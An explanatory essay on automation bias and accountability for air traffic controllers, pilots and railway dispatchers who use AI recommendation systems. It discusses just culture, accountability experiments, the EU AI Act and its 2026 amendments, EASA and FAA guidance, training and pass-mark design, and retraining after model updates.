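One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. The pilots made mistakes, but French investigators also found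 that they had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

The term describes how people assign blame, so it doesn't prove that a particular operator was blameless. A fair inquiry would also examine whether the operator had the information, time and training to do better.

Blame for an accident can extend beyond the operator most directly involved. After the Überlingen collision, a man who had lost his wife and children killed the controller who had been on duty. But in 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the controller's employer of negligent homicide.

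Companies that sell advisory software often stress that people stay in charge. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes a system that helps flight crews compare options, and quotes its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial: "The pilot remains the decision-maker." That statement supports the pilot's authority, but the company could also use it to avoid blame after an accident. Kairós also says it intends crews to be able to trace the software's reasoning, which would give the pilot better grounds for a decision.

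Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* interprets the European regulator's proposal as leaving responsibility with the end user at all times, and calls this reassuring. It is less reassuring for an air traffic supervisor who splits a sector on the software's advice without having seen the air force's notice. Aviation professionals surveyed in 2024 and 2025 accepted AI for analysis and assistance but wanted clear rules on responsibility, according to money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*

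### Just culture

Aviation uses a principle called "just culture" to reduce the fear of blame. Under the EU's 2014 regulation on occurrence reporting, organisations should not punish front-line staff for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but they need not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. This is meant to encourage people to report mistakes before those mistakes cause an accident. For example, a controller who nearly accepts a dangerous heading can report something about the software that accident records would not show.

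Because this standard depends on training, a poor course should count against the employer rather than the operator. Suppose a dispatcher accepts a running-time forecast during a snow speed limit, which the software doesn't take into account. This would be the dispatcher's own lapse if instructors had taught the limitation and tested the dispatcher on it. If it appeared only on page 90 of a manual, most of the responsibility would lie with the railway.

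Investigators can ask whether another person with similar training would have done the same, which the psychologist James Reason called the substitution test. A railway with a simulator can run this test instead of guessing the answer. It can show ten dispatchers the same screen, without revealing what happened, and give them the same two minutes to decide. If seven accept the recommendation, disciplining the dispatcher who accepted it during the incident will not fix much. The railway should hide the case among ordinary ones, because the comparison is only fair if the ten don't suspect that something is wrong with it.

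Just culture also has limits. The EU regulation leaves national criminal law in place, so an operator may still be prosecuted after a fatal accident. A written policy also does little if staff don't believe it, as the reports of possible retaliation over SMART illustrate.

### What people must be accountable for

But some accountability is useful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick again had students do several tasks with an imperfect automated aid. Some students expected to have to justify their overall performance, some the accuracy of their decisions, and others only their response speed or their performance on a separate tracking task. A comparison group did not expect to justify anything.

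Students who had to answer for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer of the events that the aid failed to report and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have the same benefit. A railway that questions its dispatchers only about punctuality may therefore get faster decisions without more checking.

The result may not fully apply to professionals. In the 1998 experiment, telling airline pilots that they would be accountable did not measurably reduce their errors. Pilots who felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But they may have been more careful people to begin with, so the experiment can't show that making other pilots feel accountable would have the same effect.

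The way an organisation holds people accountable also affects how carefully they make decisions. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed many experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain how they decided to an audience whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience wants tend to conform. For example, a dispatcher who expects the manager to favour accepting the AI's recommendation will prepare reasons for accepting it. A reviewer should therefore ask "What did you check?" about a sample of decisions that includes successful ones, without revealing beforehand which answer the railway prefers.

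### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on organisations, including the providers and deployers of AI systems. Providers develop the systems or put them on the market, and deployers, such as airlines and railways, use them in their work. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in certain products and AI for certain listed purposes.

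Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on the output, particularly when the system gives recommendations. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

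Awareness is a weak safeguard by itself. In the Berlin experiment, most students who had only heard that their assistant could fail overlooked the first fault it missed. The right to reject an output also does little for a dispatcher who has no time to make another plan. Article 26 is more promising because it refers to competence, but it doesn't define how much competence is enough.

Article 4 applies more broadly, covering providers and deployers of AI systems whatever the risk. It concerns AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use these systems sensibly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act from 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, organisations previously had to ensure sufficient AI literacy and now have to take measures to support it. The older duty already required only best efforts, so the change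 is smaller than it first appears. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the result as an "obligation of means" rather than a purely voluntary one.

An employer could therefore meet the duty by running a sensible course, even if some trainees learned little from it. A record that 200 dispatchers attended is evidence that the railway made an effort, but not that any of them can recognise a stale train position.

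The guide lists eleven changes, none of which alters Article 14 or Article 26. But the amendments postponed the high-risk duties, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for the product-safety route.

### How little of it reaches a control room directly

The purposes listed in the Act include safety components used to manage road traffic and supply electricity, but not those used in air traffic control or railway signalling. From December 2027, a motorway control centre that uses such a system will have to give suitable training to the people who oversee it. The Act places no equivalent direct duty on an air traffic control centre.

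High-risk systems covered by aviation, rail and ship-equipment law are handled through those sectors' own rules. Under *Article 108*, when the European Commission makes certain aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account". Article 106 gives a similar instruction for rail, and Article 105 for ship equipment. The aviation provision applies from 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*, but it is addressed to rule-makers, so an airline will have new duties only when they appear in aviation rules.

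The requirements that sector law must take into account are those in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section includes Article 14, on design for oversight, but not Article 26, on competent and trained people, or Article 4, on literacy. The rule-makers must therefore consider whether a controller can reject the advice, but Article 108 does not require them to consider how well an employer must train the controller to do so.

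| Duty | Who owes it | How it reaches air and rail | Application date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures to support AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Directly, for AI outside the sector-law route | 2 February 2025, amended 27 July 2026 |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | Only through sector rules that take it into account | 2 August 2028 for the product-safety route; sector rules need their own dates |
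| Competent and trained overseers (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Sector rules need not take it into account | 2 December 2027 for listed purposes, such as road traffic |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* narrows one gap by adding the same instruction to seven more articles of the main aviation regulation, including Article 27, which covers rules on training and testing pilots. Aviation also keeps its own authorities and enforcement, so an air traffic service won't have to satisfy two inspectorates about the same system.

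The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI used only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that decides the order of trains at the junction might well fall outside the definition, because it exists to reduce delay and the interlocking prevents conflicting routes. The Act would then require the railway to do little for its dispatchers beyond taking measures to support their AI literacy.

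A flow-planning tool is harder to classify. Its purpose may be to save time, but if it fails, it could send too many aircraft into one sector. Whether that endangers anyone depends on how reliably controllers and managers can refuse the traffic, so the classification may rest on an assumption about the people who receive the advice.

### EASA's proposals

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning the Act's requirements into aviation rules in two stages. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported the start of the first stage, a Notice of Proposed Amendment called NPA 2025-07. According to AVweb, its general standards cover ethics, human factors and the evidence that an AI system works as intended. They apply to software that only assists people and software that shares tasks with them. The public could comment until March 2026, and EASA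 had not issued its responses by 10 September.

The second proposal will apply these standards to particular parts of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, but on 10 September AVweb described it as still to come. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which defines the rulemaking task, lists the licensing rules for pilots and air traffic controllers among the rules EASA intends to amend. Until those licensing rules change, the general standards can shape the software without changing what an operator must know to keep a licence.

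EASA's concept papers are more detailed but not binding. EASA describes the 2024 issue as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. Applicants can still use it when preparing for approval, and EASA may apply parts of it to a particular certification project. The issue's human-factors chapter covers explanations for the end user, how people and AI share work, and what happens when either makes an error. EASA expects designers to match an explanation's detail and timing to the user's expertise and the urgency of the task. That would rule out showing a full heat map by default to a controller who has 15 seconds to decide, but would allow a longer explanation afterwards.

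In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, David Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists training objectives that cover gaps in competence and the risk of deskilling, and include one for organisations to "adapt the training to AI". The presentation also moves over-reliance from the ethics assessment to human factors, which seems the better place for it because over-reliance depends on workload and displays as well as on the person. But an organisation could meet the objective to adapt its training with either a lecture or a simulator exercise with forty scored recommendations.

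The third issue, which EASA proposed in June 2026, is the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Its text, like that of NPA 2025-07, may change.

Pilots want a stricter rule on opaque systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs and decision-making. Whether a system meets that standard depends on who needs to understand it. No pilot can retrace an ACAS X advisory in five seconds, but its engineers can reproduce the calculation afterwards. The association's demand that systems be open to scrutiny after a failure is therefore easier to meet than a demand that the crew understand each output before acting on it.

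### When the operator counts as the safeguard

In its September paper for civil aviation directors, EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that suits the risk.

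This is sensible for outputs that people can verify, such as a sum or a list of missing documents. But it gives an organisation that uses opaque recommendations a reason to overstate what its operators do, because calling the dispatcher an independent check could save the cost of qualifying the software. A dispatcher who confirms that a plan breaks no hard limit has not fully verified it, and one who uses the same train positions as the software is not independent.

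An organisation should have to measure how many software errors its dispatchers catch before its safety case can take credit for their checks. Suppose the software makes 10 dangerous errors in 10,000 recommendations. If simulator tests show that dispatchers catch 60 per cent of such errors, four remain. A safety case that assumes dispatchers catch every error would leave out those four. If a later display change lowers the detection rate to 40 per cent, six errors remain, even though the software is no worse.

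EASA's list of questions for regulators includes whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Detection rates from realistic simulations would help answer that question.

### American and British approaches

The Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and use it. Designers and operators therefore cannot excuse themselves by saying "the AI decided", but this does not settle how to divide blame between a designer who omitted a constraint and an operator who failed to notice.

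The roadmap also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service until engineers release a new version, from learning AI, which keeps changing as it operates. Operators can learn the weaknesses of a fixed version, but if a system changes every night, what a controller knows about its errors may be out of date by morning, and no instructor could prepare a course on the current version. This is a good argument for using fixed versions in recommendation systems.

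The EU Act does not cover Britain's domestic railway, where the Office of Rail and Road regulates safety. In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI*, the regulator promised to clarify the safety risks and its expectations by the end of September 2026, in a digital safety strategy and a chapter on the health and safety risks of digital systems. The announcement itself sets no training requirement.

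The regulator also uses AI in some of its own work and plans to explore new methods for checking that trains and infrastructure can work together safely. If those methods include AI recommendations, its staff, like signallers, will need to know what the software can miss and be free to disagree with it.

Existing British law is more specific about competence than the announcement. Under railway safety regulations from 2006, people who do safety-critical work must have passed a competence assessment, and their employers must monitor them and keep records. Employers must also review the assessment if the matters it covers change significantly. If a signaller was assessed before a recommendation system was introduced, that assessment could therefore need a review, even though the regulations were not written with AI in mind.

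### How much training, and which faults

None of these duties sets the number of hours a dispatcher must train before using a recommendation system. A fixed number would be easy to inspect but might achieve little, because dispatchers who see only correct recommendations for three hours learn almost nothing about errors. It would be better to require practice on every important weakness the provider has documented, and on cases in which the software makes no recommendation. The Berlin results support this approach, since students who had encountered one kind of fault were no better prepared for another.

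This training need not take long. If the provider lists eight weaknesses and each trainee sees three examples of each, the course needs 24 wrong recommendations. Mixing in 72 right ones makes 96 cases, which take a little over three hours at two minutes each, not counting discussion. Dispatchers may need much longer to practise planning without the software, and a railway should count those hours separately.

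A provider has little commercial reason to publish a long list of its system's weaknesses, and its customers will find others later. A regulator could require providers and customers to share the weaknesses they know about, so that other railways can use a fault found on one railway in their training. Reports made under just culture would be a good source of training cases.

### What a pass should mean

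An instructor might require trainees to catch at least nine of ten wrong recommendations. A trainee who catches only 80 per cent in the long run would still pass about 38 per cent of the time, and one who catches 95 per cent would fail about 9 per cent of the time.

With 30 wrong recommendations and a pass mark of 27, still 90 per cent, the weaker trainee passes only about 12 per cent of the time and the stronger one fails about 6 per cent of the time. A rule that sets a percentage but not the number of cases therefore leaves much to chance. The railway can spread the cases over several sessions. It also needs to limit how many correct recommendations a trainee may reject, or trainees could pass by rejecting everything.

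Some errors need a separate rule, because a trainee may be ready to work after missing three small inefficiencies but not after missing a single plan that breaks a hard limit. An assessor could weigh the nature of each fault, as in the NATS examination, provided that different assessors judge the same performance similarly.

### After a model update

An update can improve the software but make its operators' errors worse. Suppose a system gives 20 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, 16 during disruption and 4 in ordinary traffic. Dispatchers have learned this pattern, so they catch 90 per cent of the errors during disruption but only 25 per cent in ordinary traffic. On average, they miss 1.6 errors during disruption and 3 in ordinary traffic, or 4.6 in total.

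The new version halves the number of errors to 10, but 8 of them now occur in ordinary traffic. If the dispatchers keep checking as before, they miss 0.2 errors during disruption and 6 in ordinary traffic, a total of 6.2, up from 4.6 with the old version.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). In their experiments, a more accurate version of a model could lower the joint performance of people and AI if it made errors where users had learned to trust the old one. The researchers proposed training models to avoid new errors of this kind, at the expense of some accuracy. That trade-off could be worthwhile for a control room, where retraining everybody is expensive.

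The European licensing regulation already requires controllers to complete conversion training before they work in a changed operational environment. The training organisation chooses the method, duration and assessment to fit the change. The regulation does not specify when a model update counts as such a change, and a supplier could describe almost any update as minor.

A practical test is to run the old and new versions on several thousand stored cases and sort the differences by type of traffic. If the new version corrects old errors and adds few new ones, a short notice may be enough. If new errors appear in cases operators have stopped checking, they need practice on those cases before the new version goes live. The test would also show where the advice has changed from one good plan to another, which would surprise operators even though the new advice isn't wrong.

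Frequent updates require a lot of training time. If each update takes half a day of training for 200 dispatchers, monthly updates use 1,200 working days a year and quarterly ones use 400. A railway therefore has good reason to combine routine changes into a few releases. It should not delay a fix for a dangerous fault, but it can tell dispatchers to reject the affected recommendations until the corrected version and the training are ready.
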